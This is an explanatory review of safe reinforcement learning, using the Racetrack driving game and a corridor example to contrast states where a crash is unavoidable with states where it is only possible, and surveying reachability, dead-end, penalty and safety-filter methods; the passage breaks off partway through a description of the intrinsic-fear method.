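# Predicting unavoidable and possible safety violations in reinforcement learning

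## States where a crash is certain and states where it is possible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The program inevitably makes mistakes as it learns, and in many settings a mistake can make a robot fall or wreck a car. Researchers have therefore tried to teach such programs to recognise dangerous states early. In some of these states, a crash will follow whatever the program does, while in others a crash may follow but the program can still avoid it. For example, a car that has entered a bend too fast for its brakes is certain to crash, but one driving close to the barrier can still steer away. A method that detects one kind of state may not detect the other.

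In the bachelor's thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning with LTL Auxiliary Tasks* (Saarland University, 2022), Closheim trained programs to predict both kinds of state in Racetrack, a small driving game. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. Racetrack is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it a good example for showing what the two predictions measure.

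### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state, which in the simplest case contains everything that affects what happens next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every action. An episode is one run, from a start state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

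The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours collecting rewards sooner. It also shrinks distant penalties, so an agent that cannot avoid a penalty does better to delay it.

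A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy. An action-value function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. In current practice, a neural network estimates these values, represents the policy directly, or does both with shared layers.

All of this works best when rewards are frequent, but they are often sparse. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) describes sparse-reward settings as those where the reward is zero for most state-action pairs and nonzero only on success or failure. An agent that crashes on its thirtieth step receives a single negative reward and cannot tell from it which of the thirty actions caused the crash.

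### Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game and later became a benchmark in planning and reinforcement learning. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that the Saarland group uses. The map is a grid of free cells and walls, with a start line and a goal line. The car has a position (x, y) and an integer velocity (vx, vy). At each step, the agent adds −1, 0 or +1 to each component of the velocity, which gives nine possible accelerations. The car then moves in a straight line by the new velocity.

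A car can crash or win anywhere along the line, not only at its end. The rules divide the line into as many points as the larger velocity component and round each point to the nearest cell, so a car at (0, 0) with velocity (3, 1) passes through (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The car crashes if any of these cells is a wall or lies off the map, and wins if one is on the goal line. If a move would do both, whichever comes first counts.

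The game has two settings, the start position and the motor noise. With a normal start, the car begins on a random cell of the start line; with a random start, it begins on any free cell of the map. In the deterministic mode, every acceleration works. In the noisy mode, the motor fails with probability 0.1 at each step, which Gros and colleagues compare to driving on a wet road. When the motor fails, the car keeps its current velocity, which is harmless in open space but causes a crash where the car needed to brake.

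Closheim's agents receive 100 for reaching the goal, −20 for a crash and 0 on every other step. Gros and colleagues had used −50 for a crash in 2020. A year later, *Tracking the Race*, a master's thesis by Gros (2021), tested penalties from 0 to −100 and found that −30 to −20 worked best on the map Barto-small. Harsher penalties prevented some agents from learning the way from the start line to the goal, while milder ones led to faster and riskier driving. On a ring-shaped map the best penalty depended on the start mode, so −20 is a sensible setting for Barto-small but has no more general justification.

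Closheim set the discount factor to 0.95. Reaching the goal on the 15th step is then worth 100 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 points, and reaching it on the 20th is worth about 38. A crash subtracts 20 points on the first step and about 12.6 on the tenth.

In these experiments, the agent receives fifteen numbers rather than a picture of the map. Four give its position and velocity, eight give the distance to the nearest wall in each of eight directions, and three measure the distance to the goal.

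Racetrack's reward is very sparse, since every non-zero reward comes at the end of an episode. Gros measured how this affects agents trained with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns action values. The agents began by driving at random. On Barto-small, with a normal start and no noise, six training runs differed only in their random seed. The fastest run first reached the goal after 825 episodes and the slowest after 3,282. On the larger map Barto-big, the agent never reached the goal in 20,000 episodes and learned only to avoid crashing. Random starts solved that problem because some of them put the car close to the goal. Gros and colleagues found that training converged very poorly when they made the reward less sparse by adding a small penalty for every step.

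Early in Gros's training runs on Racetrack, nearly every episode ended in a crash. An agent at this stage therefore collects plenty of evidence about crashing and very little about winning. This is one reason to hope that predictions about crashes could give the network something to learn from while wins are rare.

### A car in a straight corridor

Take a corridor one cell wide that ends in a wall, and a car that is heading for the wall at 4 cells a step. Assume for now that the motor works. The car can reduce its speed by 1 at each step, so its next moves cover 3, 2 and 1 cells, and then it stands still. It needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells. (From speed v the stopping distance is v(v − 1)/2.)

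The agent therefore needs at least 6 free cells ahead to avoid the crash. With 5, the car moves 3 cells, then 2, which puts it directly in front of the wall at a speed of 2. Braking lowers the speed to 1, and the car hits the wall on its third move. No other choice helps, because braking less only makes the car travel further.

Now suppose that the car does not brake. Its first move of 4 cells leaves 2 free cells in the first corridor and 1 in the second, so in both corridors its next move of 4 cells ends in the wall. A measure of danger based on how soon a coasting car crashes would give the two starting states the same score, even though the car can still stop in time from one and is certain to crash from the other.

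The two measures can even rank states in opposite orders. A car at speed 10 with 44 free cells ahead would crash on its fifth move if it coasted, while the slower car with 6 free cells would crash on its second. But the faster car needs 45 cells to stop, so it will hit the wall by its ninth move however hard it brakes, while the slower car can still stop in time.

In the noisy mode, the car with 6 free cells must brake successfully four times in a row, from speed 4 down to 0, to avoid a crash. The probability of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With more room, braking can fail once or twice and the car can still avoid a crash. The following figures, calculated from the rules of the game, are for a car at speed 4 that always brakes, which is the best it can do.

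| Free cells ahead | Can the car stop if the motor works? | Move on which a coasting car crashes | Lowest achievable chance of a crash with 10% motor failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 2nd | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 2nd | 34% |
| 7 | yes | 2nd | 28% |
| 8 | yes | 3rd | 21% |
| 9 | yes | 3rd | 13% |
| 10 | yes | 3rd | 5% |

The car's ability to stop changes between 5 and 6 cells, the coasting count changes between 7 and 8, and the chance of a crash falls with each additional cell. A network that learns to predict one of these columns has not necessarily learned to predict the others.

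In principle, an accurate value function would already reflect the danger of a crash. With 5 free cells and a working motor, the best available return is −20 × 0.95², or about −18, and coasting yields −19. With 6 cells the car can stop, which yields 0 and leaves open the chance of reaching the goal later, so the value would fall sharply from 6 cells to 5. A separate prediction is still useful because the agent has to learn this difference from rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode, while a direct label on the state would give it the same information at once.

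### Failed, doomed and viable states

A safety condition is a yes-or-no property of states that the agent must keep true, such as not having hit a wall. A violation is a state in which the condition is false. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains, an agent that only avoids actions leading straight to a violation can still reach a state that has not failed yet but from which failure is unavoidable. In the corridor with 5 free cells, the car can brake to 3, hold at 4 or accelerate to 5 on its first move without hitting the wall. Whichever it chooses, by the third move at the latest, every action makes it hit the wall.

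States therefore fall into three sets. Some are already violations. Others are still safe, but every course of action from them ends in a violation; these are unavoidable-violation states, or doomed states. The rest are viable, meaning that at least one course of action from each one keeps the agent safe forever. Control theorists call the set of viable states the viability kernel and every state outside it unviable, which includes both violations and doomed states.

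*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the three sets with a toy model of a spaceship that has five states. In state 5, the ship has crashed. State 4 is doomed, because the ship is still intact but will eventually reach state 5. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, meaning the ship can stay safe, but once it enters state 3 it can never return to states 1 and 2. Viability requires only that a crash can be avoided, so a Racetrack car that has parked in a dead end for the rest of the episode is also viable, even though it will never win.

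Papers on this topic define "safe" differently. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call a state safe as long as it has not failed. In their example, a car on a slope too steep for its engine will roll into the crash zone whatever the driver does, but it counts as safe until it gets there. They chose this definition because engineers can easily specify what a fallen robot looks like, but find it hard to tell whether a robot will recover. They note that other authors reserve "safe" for viable states, from which failure can still be avoided. Schmalz and Jain (2026) use this stricter sense in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, where a state is safe only if some policy starting there never leads to failure. By their definition, the car is unsafe from the moment it can no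 longer climb back.

States where a crash is certain are not rare in Racetrack. Gros also tested cars that began with a random velocity, but left out the variant where these cars began on the start line, because it had more starting states with an inevitable crash than solvable ones. With random positions and velocities and no noise, the best agent won 65% of its races. An agent trained with the same method won all of its races when the cars started from a standstill. Some of the difference is presumably due to races in which a crash was already inevitable at the start.

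### Three meanings of "possible"

A crash is certain if every course of action leads to it, and possible if at least one does. One course of action that leads to a crash is therefore enough to prove that a crash is possible, but one that avoids it disproves only that it is certain. By this definition, a crash is also possible in every state where it is certain. To separate the two kinds of state, the definition of a possible-violation state must also require that the agent can still avoid the violation.

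That leaves open how the violation might come about, and here the literature uses one word for three things.

A violation may be possible because the agent could choose a bad action. Almost every state in Racetrack is dangerous in this sense, because even a parked car can set off and drive into a wall given enough time. The notion is useful only with a time limit, such as a crash within three steps, or when applied to particular actions. Gros calls an action fatal if it crashes the car or takes it into a state where a crash is unavoidable. For Schmalz and Jain, a policy commits a fault when it picks an action that may lead from a state where a safe policy exists to one where none does. Such an action turns a possible violation into an unavoidable one, often several steps before anything visible happens.

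A violation may also be possible by chance, even if the agent makes no mistakes. In the noisy mode, the car with 6 free cells ahead could crash this way. The parked car could not, however close it is to the wall, because a motor failure leaves its speed at zero. Closheim first defined the danger zone by whether some path leads to a crash, then narrowed this for Racetrack to the path on which the motor fails every time.

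Finally, a violation may be possible under the agent's current policy, given the actions it tends to take. In the earlier corridor with 6 free cells and a reliable motor, a policy that always brakes never crashes. A policy that picks one of the nine accelerations at random, as Gros's agents did when training began, avoids a crash only if it happens to brake four times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 6,561. Labels for this kind of danger therefore go out of date as the agent improves, unlike labels for what a bad action or a motor failure could do, which depend only on the map and the rules.

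Gros's results show the difference between the danger in a state and the danger under a policy. With random starts from a standstill and no noise, the deep Q-learning agent won all 10,000 test races. In a separate test of single decisions in the same setting, 1.35% of its choices were fatal. Gros attributes this difference to the agent avoiding states where it would choose badly. A bad action could have wrecked the car in those states, and under the agent's policy it probably would have, but the agent seldom reached them.

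In Racetrack, a motor failure leaves the car's velocity unchanged, which is also the effect of one of the nine actions. Any crash that chance can cause could therefore also result from bad choices, and the states from which every path ends in a crash are the same with and without noise. Neither conclusion would necessarily hold in a game where a gust of wind could push the car sideways.

Noise does affect which states are viable, meaning that the agent can stay safe from them forever. Schmalz and Jain count a state as unsafe if no policy can guarantee that it avoids failure, which amounts to assuming that chance always produces the worst possible outcome. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that a viable state allow the agent to avoid failure "almost surely", that is, with probability 1. By either standard, the cars with 6 and 10 free cells are viable in the deterministic mode but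 not in the noisy one. Noise has the same effect on any other moving car that would hit a wall if it coasted, since an unbroken run of motor failures is always possible, however unlikely. None of these cars is certain to crash, so noise creates a wide band of states where a crash is uncertain but even the best policy cannot rule it out.

Eisele and colleagues relax the definition to deal with this, counting a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps. They limit the steps because their noise has no upper bound, so safety can't be guaranteed indefinitely. They describe failure from the remaining states as unavoidable with high probability, but those states also include ones with a much lower risk. If δ were 0.05, the car with 10 free cells would be unviable even though its risk of crashing is only about 5.4%. When outcomes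 depend on chance, someone has to choose how much risk makes a state unviable, so the label reflects that choice as well as the state itself.

Researchers have developed four approaches from these ideas. One predicts only the states from which no policy can avoid a violation. Another estimates how likely a violation is. Closheim's approach trains the network to predict both unavoidable and possible violations as side tasks while it learns to drive, and a fourth gives the policy an estimate of how far away failure is. The approaches differ in which states they mark as dangerous, how their predictions affect the agent's behaviour when reward is sparse, and whether those predictions remain accurate on maps the agent has never seen.

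## The case for predicting only what no policy can avoid

The least restrictive of the four approaches marks a state as dangerous only if every course of action from it ends in a violation. The argument for it is simplest in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent starts in a viable state and follows a rule that forbids only actions that cause a violation or lead to an unavoidable-violation state. Every viable state has at least one action that leads to another viable state, so the agent can always follow the rule, and it stays safe as long as it does. The rule excludes no safe behaviour, because any run that passes through an unavoidable-violation state ends in a violation. Marking fewer states would let the agent enter a state from which it cannot avoid a violation, while marking more would forbid some safe behaviour.

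In the corridor, a stricter rule can slow a car down without making it safer. Suppose a car has 10 free cells ahead and a reliable motor. A rule against every state from which a coasting car would crash within three moves limits this car to speed 3. Yet at speed 5 the car can still stop in time, because it covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells while braking.

The boundary also depends only on the world. In Racetrack, the map and the rules for moving determine which states are doomed, regardless of the agent's driving skill or the size of its rewards, so a label that is right at the start of training stays right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier methods are too cautious because they judge a state by what the current task policy would do there. An agent that cannot yet take a bend at speed will then rate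 the bend as dangerous, avoid it and never find out that a better driver could get through.

### Origins in robotics and control theory

Roboticists came to the idea while working on how to plan paths around obstacles. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama defined such a state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles, so a collision may be inevitable because a truck is approaching, not only because the robot's brakes are weak.

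*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall, which it cannot avoid hitting. At low speeds the region is hardly larger than the obstacles, but it grows greatly as speed increases. This also happens in the corridor, where the number of positions from which hitting a wall is unavoidable equals the stopping distance, and rises from 6 at speed 4 to 45 at speed 10.

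Control theorists studied the same boundary through the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can stay safe forever. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed much of the theory, and Eisele and colleagues cite his 2011 book with Bayen and Saint-Pierre as a source for their definition. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* connects this theory to work on inevitable collision states. It criticises most earlier approximations of those states as either too conservative or unable to guarantee safety, and adapts a viability kernel algorithm to improve on them. No method can guarantee safety forever among moving obstacles in general, but this one does so in two special cases.

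### Computing the set exactly

When the states are few enough to list, a computer can find the doomed ones by working backwards from the crashes:

1. Start with the set of all crash states.
2. Add every state whose actions all lead into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The table shows the result for a car with a reliable motor driving towards the wall in the corridor. Each entry is a number of free cells ahead of the car.

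| Speed | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 | Viable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

In round 1, the computer adds to the set the states from which even a braking car hits the wall on its next move. It adds the state with speed 4 and 5 free cells in round 3, because by then all three of the car's options lead to states already in the set. Braking leads to speed 3 with 2 free cells, which joined in round 2. Holding the speed leads to speed 4 with 1 free cell, and accelerating leads to speed 5 with none, both of which joined in round 1. Round 4 adds nothing at these speeds.

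The procedure finds exactly the states from which a crash is unavoidable. From a state added in round n, the car crashes within n moves whatever it does, and the best driving delays the crash until move n. A state that is never added has at least one action leading to another such state, so the car can stay outside the set forever. Closheim assigns each state in the unavoidable crash zone a degree equal to its round number, with crash states at zero.

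With noise, the computer can use either of two rules in step 2. It can add a state if every action is certain to lead into the set, or if every action might. In Racetrack, the first rule gives the same doomed states as without noise. The second also includes every state in which the car is moving and would crash if its motor kept failing.

Listing every state is practical only for small problems. A Racetrack map with 500 free cells and 21 possible speeds in each direction has about 220,000 states, which a laptop can handle easily. A more realistic car model needs six numbers to describe its state, and a grid with 100 values for each has a trillion points. For problems of that size, researchers train a neural network to approximate the set.

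### Learning the set from distances to failure

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) proposed a way of doing this in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis is a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can stay safe. It uses a function l(s) that measures how far state s is from failure, positive for safe states and negative for violations. A run's score is the lowest l it reaches, because a single violation is enough to fail. The value V(s) is the best score any policy can achieve from s.

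If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually violates the condition, so the state is either doomed or already a violation. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the agent safe forever. The size of V(s) shows how close to failure the agent must come even if it acts perfectly.

To learn V, the agent needs an equation linking each state to the next. The lowest distance over a run is either the distance now or the lowest distance later, and the agent can influence only the second. With s′ for the state that follows action a, this gives

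V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Unfortunately, this equation has more than one solution. If l never falls below −1, a function that equals −1 everywhere also satisfies it, although it declares the whole world doomed. A learner that starts with this estimate will never correct it. Fisac and colleagues solved the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

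The discount acts as if the run stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, in which case the current distance counts as the result. With the discount, there is only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimate. This is because taking the maximum over actions and then the minimum with l(s) cannot increase the largest difference between two estimates of V, and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

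Discounting can make a doomed state appear safe, as the car with speed 4 and 5 free cells shows. Let l be the distance to the wall in cells, counted so that l = 1 when the car touches the wall, and let l = −1 after a crash. If the car brakes as hard as it can, l goes from 6 to 3 to 1 before the crash. Without a discount, the car's value is −1. The equation gives −0.87 with γ = 0.99 and −0.37 with γ = 0.95. With γ = 0.9 the value is +0.22, and the car appears to be safe.

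An exact solution can err only in this direction, because the discount replaces part of the minimum with l(s), which is never smaller, and so can only raise the value. The discount can hide a crash that is several steps away, but it never makes a viable state look doomed. Whether a crash is hidden also depends on the choice of l. If a crash counts as −10 instead of −1, the same car gets a negative value even with γ = 0.9, although the true boundary has not moved. Designers can reduce missed alarms by raising γ towards 1 during training, but the updates then converge more slowly.

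*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead replaces the minimum over time with an accumulated running cost, the form used in ordinary reinforcement learning. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly on the set that Hamilton-Jacobi analysis would compute, and checks the learned values against a numerical solution on one classical benchmark.

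### Dead ends

To use the distance function l, someone must define how far every state is from failure. That is easy for a car and a wall but harder in a video game or a hospital. A second method requires someone to specify only which endings are bad. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which every sequence of actions eventually leads to an undesired ending, possibly after many steps.

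To find these states, they train a separate, undiscounted value function with its own reward of −1 for an undesired ending and 0 for everything else. The value of a state under the best policy is then minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending, so it equals −1 exactly where a bad ending is certain. With a discount of γ = 0.99, a certain crash 30 steps away would instead have a value of −0.74, the same as a 74% chance of crashing right now.

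They use this function to restrict how the agent explores. If an action leads into a dead end with probability p, the agent should choose it with probability at most 1 − p. The agent doesn't know p, but it can learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Every dead end contributes −1 to this average and no other state contributes more than 0, so Q(s, a) is at most −p. The following cap is therefore always strict enough:

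probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

An action certain to end badly gets a cap of 0, and one with no risk gets a cap of 1. Without caps, the random driver described earlier, which approaches the wall at speed 4 with 6 free cells, has one chance in 6,561 of stopping in time. With caps, a reliable motor and an accurate Q, it always stops, because braking is the only action with a cap above 0.

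Fatemi and colleagues had in mind a difficulty they call the bridge effect, in which many dead ends lie around the start and the rewards are far away. If half the actions at each of 20 steps lead off the bridge, a random explorer gets across about once in a million attempts. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares a random walk that obeys the cap with standard exploration methods in two sets of experiments, one of which includes the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

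When every action carries some risk, the caps can be impossible to satisfy. In the noisy mode, the car with 6 free cells has a 66% chance of stopping if it brakes and no chance otherwise. The caps on its action probabilities add up to 0.66, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the designer has to relax the rule.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues also apply the idea to medicine, looking for states in which an intensive-care patient will die whatever the treatment. Researchers in this setting cannot try out new treatments and have only past records. Identifying states to avoid is a more modest goal than finding the best treatment, and Fatemi and colleagues argue that the records are better suited to it.

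### How large the penalty must be

An agent could also avoid doomed states without a separate prediction if the penalty for a violation is high enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) works out how high the penalty must be. The paper calls doomed states "irrecoverable". It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that a violation always comes within H steps of reaching an irrecoverable state, though the designer may not know H. In the corridor, H is the top speed minus one.

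After a violation, the agent in their model stays where it is and receives −C at every step forever. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that enters an irrecoverable state can at best collect r_max for H steps and −C from then on. An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min forever. The safe choice is always better if

[ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

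which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, 1.7 if H is 100 and 151 if H is 500. The required penalty C grows exponentially with the delay H, because the agent discounts a distant disaster while it collects rewards along the way.

Racetrack without noise has no such rewards on the way. The best return is negative from a doomed state and at least zero from a viable one, so any crash penalty makes a perfect agent avoid the doomed states. The size of the penalty matters in this game because real agents are imperfect. *Safe Value Functions* proves, in a more general setting, that some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe and that larger penalties do not harm that policy. Larger penalties can still harm learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised C, their agent committed substantially fewer violations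 but took longer to learn to collect rewards, a milder form of the problem that harsh crash penalties caused for some of Gros's agents.

The agent still needs to foresee violations, so Thomas and colleagues give it a learned model of the world. Their proof requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent assumes the worst state in the set, which gives a lower bound on the value of each action. If at least one action has a bound no lower than the return from collecting r_min forever, the action with the highest bound is safe.

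In the experiments, however, the agent averaged over several models instead of assuming the worst, because the cautious version explored too little. The guarantee therefore does not cover the tested algorithm. That algorithm looked 10 steps ahead while controlling four simulated robots, which had to move forward without falling over or, in one robot's case, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four safe-learning methods that used no model, and it committed far fewer violations.

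Their suggestion for random environments does not work as it stands. They call an action irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards has a probability of at least p of ending in a violation, and they assume that a violation then occurs within H steps with probability at least q. A large enough penalty separates good actions from bad ones only if qγᴴ is greater than p, where γ is the discount factor. But they note that q cannot be greater than p, so this condition can never hold. This happens because an action with a risk just below p is nearly as bad as one with a risk just above it, and no penalty can make them very different. The method would need a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

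### Safety filters and labels in current work

Recent systems combine these ideas with learned models of the world. In Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, one policy performs the task and another acts as a safety filter. At each step, the filter policy sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If the task policy proposes a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead.

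The filter policy learns entirely inside a model of the environment, where failures do no damage. It receives 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for a failure, which ends the run. With γ = 0.99, values range from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for no failure. Each value implies a lower bound on the expected time to failure, such as 69 steps for a value of 0 and 138 steps for a value of 50. A small extra penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

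The model is reliable only where it has enough training data. Dyna-SAuR therefore trains several models and treats states where their predictions disagree as failures too. At first, this makes the filter stricter than the true boundary requires. As the agent collects more data, the models agree over a wider area and the filter allows more.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with 10 runs each: moving a cart to the end of its track while balancing a pole, and walking on two legs. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the others, and no more than one per run on the cart task. Among the methods designed for safety, it earned the highest rewards on the cart task and matched the best on the walking task, but a method that ignored safety did better on both. The failure counts exclude the initial data, 30,000 steps with the cart and 4 million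 with the walker, which was collected without any safety constraints. The comparison is still fair because the other methods received the same amount of data or practice before the counting started. But the results don't show that a system can learn safely without prior data about its surroundings.

How many states are doomed in a realistic problem? Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured this for a small simulated racing car. They sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle and simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each. Eighteen of these combined three levels of braking with six ways of steering, and the other four were swerves at full throttle. For each manoeuvre μ they recorded c_μ(s), the smallest clearance from the obstacle over 1.5 seconds, and gave the state the label

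y(s) = tanh( (largest c_μ(s) over all manoeuvres) / κ )

where κ sets the scale. The label is positive if at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacle, and a neural network then learns to predict it.

The car was already touching the obstacle in 8.57% of the states. Adding the doomed states, from which no manoeuvre could prevent a collision, raised the unsafe share to 10.95%. Of the states where the car was not touching the obstacle, 2.60% were therefore doomed. This share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37% above 4, which agrees with LaValle's remark about speed. The overall figure depends on how the states were sampled, but it suggests that a rule against doomed states would barely restrict a car like this one.

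Vamsi and colleagues then used the network in a safety filter for a racing planner and tested it on 200 new track layouts at each of two speeds.

| Speed | Controller | Successful | Crashed or left the track | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | planner with filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | planner with filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |

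At the higher speed, the filter prevented all 12 accidents and left the number of successes almost unchanged, but 11 more cars stalled. At the lower speed, where the planner rarely crashed, the filter may have prevented a few successes. A stalled car is viable, so the filter does not prevent stalling. A safety margin may also have contributed to the stalls and any lost successes. Without a margin, the network for obstacles classified 1.70% of the unsafe test states as safe, so the researchers raised the threshold until it missed none of them. The filter then also forbade some states that were not doomed. At 6 metres per second, the filter failed completely and steered the car into the wall because the front tyres had reached the limit of their grip.

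In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned the boundary from real driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around an obstacle. The researchers added mirrored and shifted copies of the data, bringing the total to about 4.4 million samples. They then trained a network on Fisac's discounted equation with the signs reversed, so that positive values mean danger. Their distance function combines the gap to the obstacle with the car's margin before it skids, because a swerve that avoids the obstacle may still end in a spin.

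They then trained a steering policy in simulation on a slippery road and penalized it whenever it left the learned safe set. Over ten runs, the policy always reached its target beyond the obstacle, while a version that used only the current distance to danger reached it in 70% of runs. Neither version hit the obstacle, so the prediction helped the car recover after the swerve rather than avoid the collision. In one comparison on a real car at about 15 metres per second, the car slid sideways at no more than 0.67 metres per second under the new policy, against 1.24 under a conventional planner.

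### Only as good as the best recovery found

The main objection to this approach is that the learned boundary depends on what the learner has discovered, while the true boundary depends only on the world. Every method in this section takes a maximum over actions or policies, and a learner can take it only over those it has discovered. If it has not yet found that swerving would save the car, it will predict that a crash is unavoidable. This undermines the claim that the labels are independent of skill. The error can also persist, because an agent that avoids a state after finding no way out will not discover one there.

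The racing-car experiment shows how large the effect can be. With a single emergency manoeuvre, Vamsi and colleagues would have called 6.53% of the apparently safe states doomed. With 18 manoeuvres the share fell to 2.61%, and four more lowered it only to 2.60%. About three in five of the original alarms were therefore false. If the model of the car is accurate, one successful manoeuvre proves that the car can avoid the obstacle, so adding manoeuvres can remove false alarms but can't create missed ones. The levelling-off is encouraging but does not prove that the remaining 2.60% are doomed, since a manoeuvre not among the 22 might still avoid the obstacle.

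A neural network offers no such assurance. When it estimates the value of actions absent from its data, some estimates will be too optimistic, and taking the maximum selects those. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by favouring the safest actions in the drivers' data without relying on the single best estimate. Their method is therefore unlikely to count a rescue that none of the five drivers attempted.

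Supporters of the approach reply that recovering is usually easier to learn than the task itself. In the corridor, the best recovery is to brake, while winning a race requires finding a route to the goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a separate policy that ignores the task reward and only minimises unsafe behaviour, and they judge every state by what that policy could achieve. The filter in Dyna-SAuR works the same way, and it avoids the trap because it can be trained on simulated recoveries that would be too dangerous to try in the world. This requires a model that is accurate for a wide range of actions in each state. Each action of the walking robot consists of six numbers, so covering that range took millions of unconstrained steps.

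The objection is much weaker in Racetrack, because the backward computation considers every action in every state and needs no recovery policy. For a car with a short list of sensible manoeuvres, a large library of recovery policies seems to work nearly as well. The objection is most serious for systems like the walking robot, where nobody can list the possible recoveries or compute the true boundary for comparison.

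Even a perfect predictor gives no warning of a possible crash if it marks only crashes that are certain to happen. In the noisy mode, for example, it would not mark the car with 6 free cells, which has a 34% risk of crashing even if it drives perfectly. The stricter definition, which marks every state where no policy can guarantee safety, can give too many warnings. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that among many people or robots, so many states can count as inevitable collisions that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They replaced the yes-or-no label with an estimated probability of collision, so that the robot could keep moving as long as the risk was acceptable.

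## The case for predicting how likely a violation is

The second approach estimates the probability that a violation will follow from each state, or from each action in a state. One reason to use it is that the world is noisy. In the noisy corridor, a car with 6 free cells has a 34% risk of crashing and a car with 10 has a 5% risk, but neither the label for certain crashes nor the stricter label distinguishes between them. A designer who would accept only the smaller risk needs a probability estimate to tell the two cases apart.

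Agents also make mistakes, which have the same effect as noise. Suppose the motor is reliable but the driver forgets to brake one time in ten and coasts instead. From speed 4 with 6 free cells, this driver also crashes 34% of the time. If we assume perfect driving, we label the state safe, but that label is of little use early in training, when mistakes are most common.

The labels are also easy to collect. To estimate the probability of a violation, the agent only has to record whether one followed each state. This requires a signal that marks failures, but no simulator, search or measure of distance to failure. Proving that a violation is unavoidable is harder because it requires checking every course of action from the state.

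### Intrinsic fear

An early method of this kind was developed to address forgetting in deep Q-learning, which trains its network on a store of recent experience called a replay buffer. Once an agent has learned to avoid crashes, the old crashes drop out of the buffer, the network loses what it learned from them, and the agent starts to crash again. A large penalty does not help, because the penalties leave the buffer with the crashes.

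In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) added a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise states that lead to a catastrophe within k steps. It works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the last k states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The agent never discards the danger states.
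2. The fear model F trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe.
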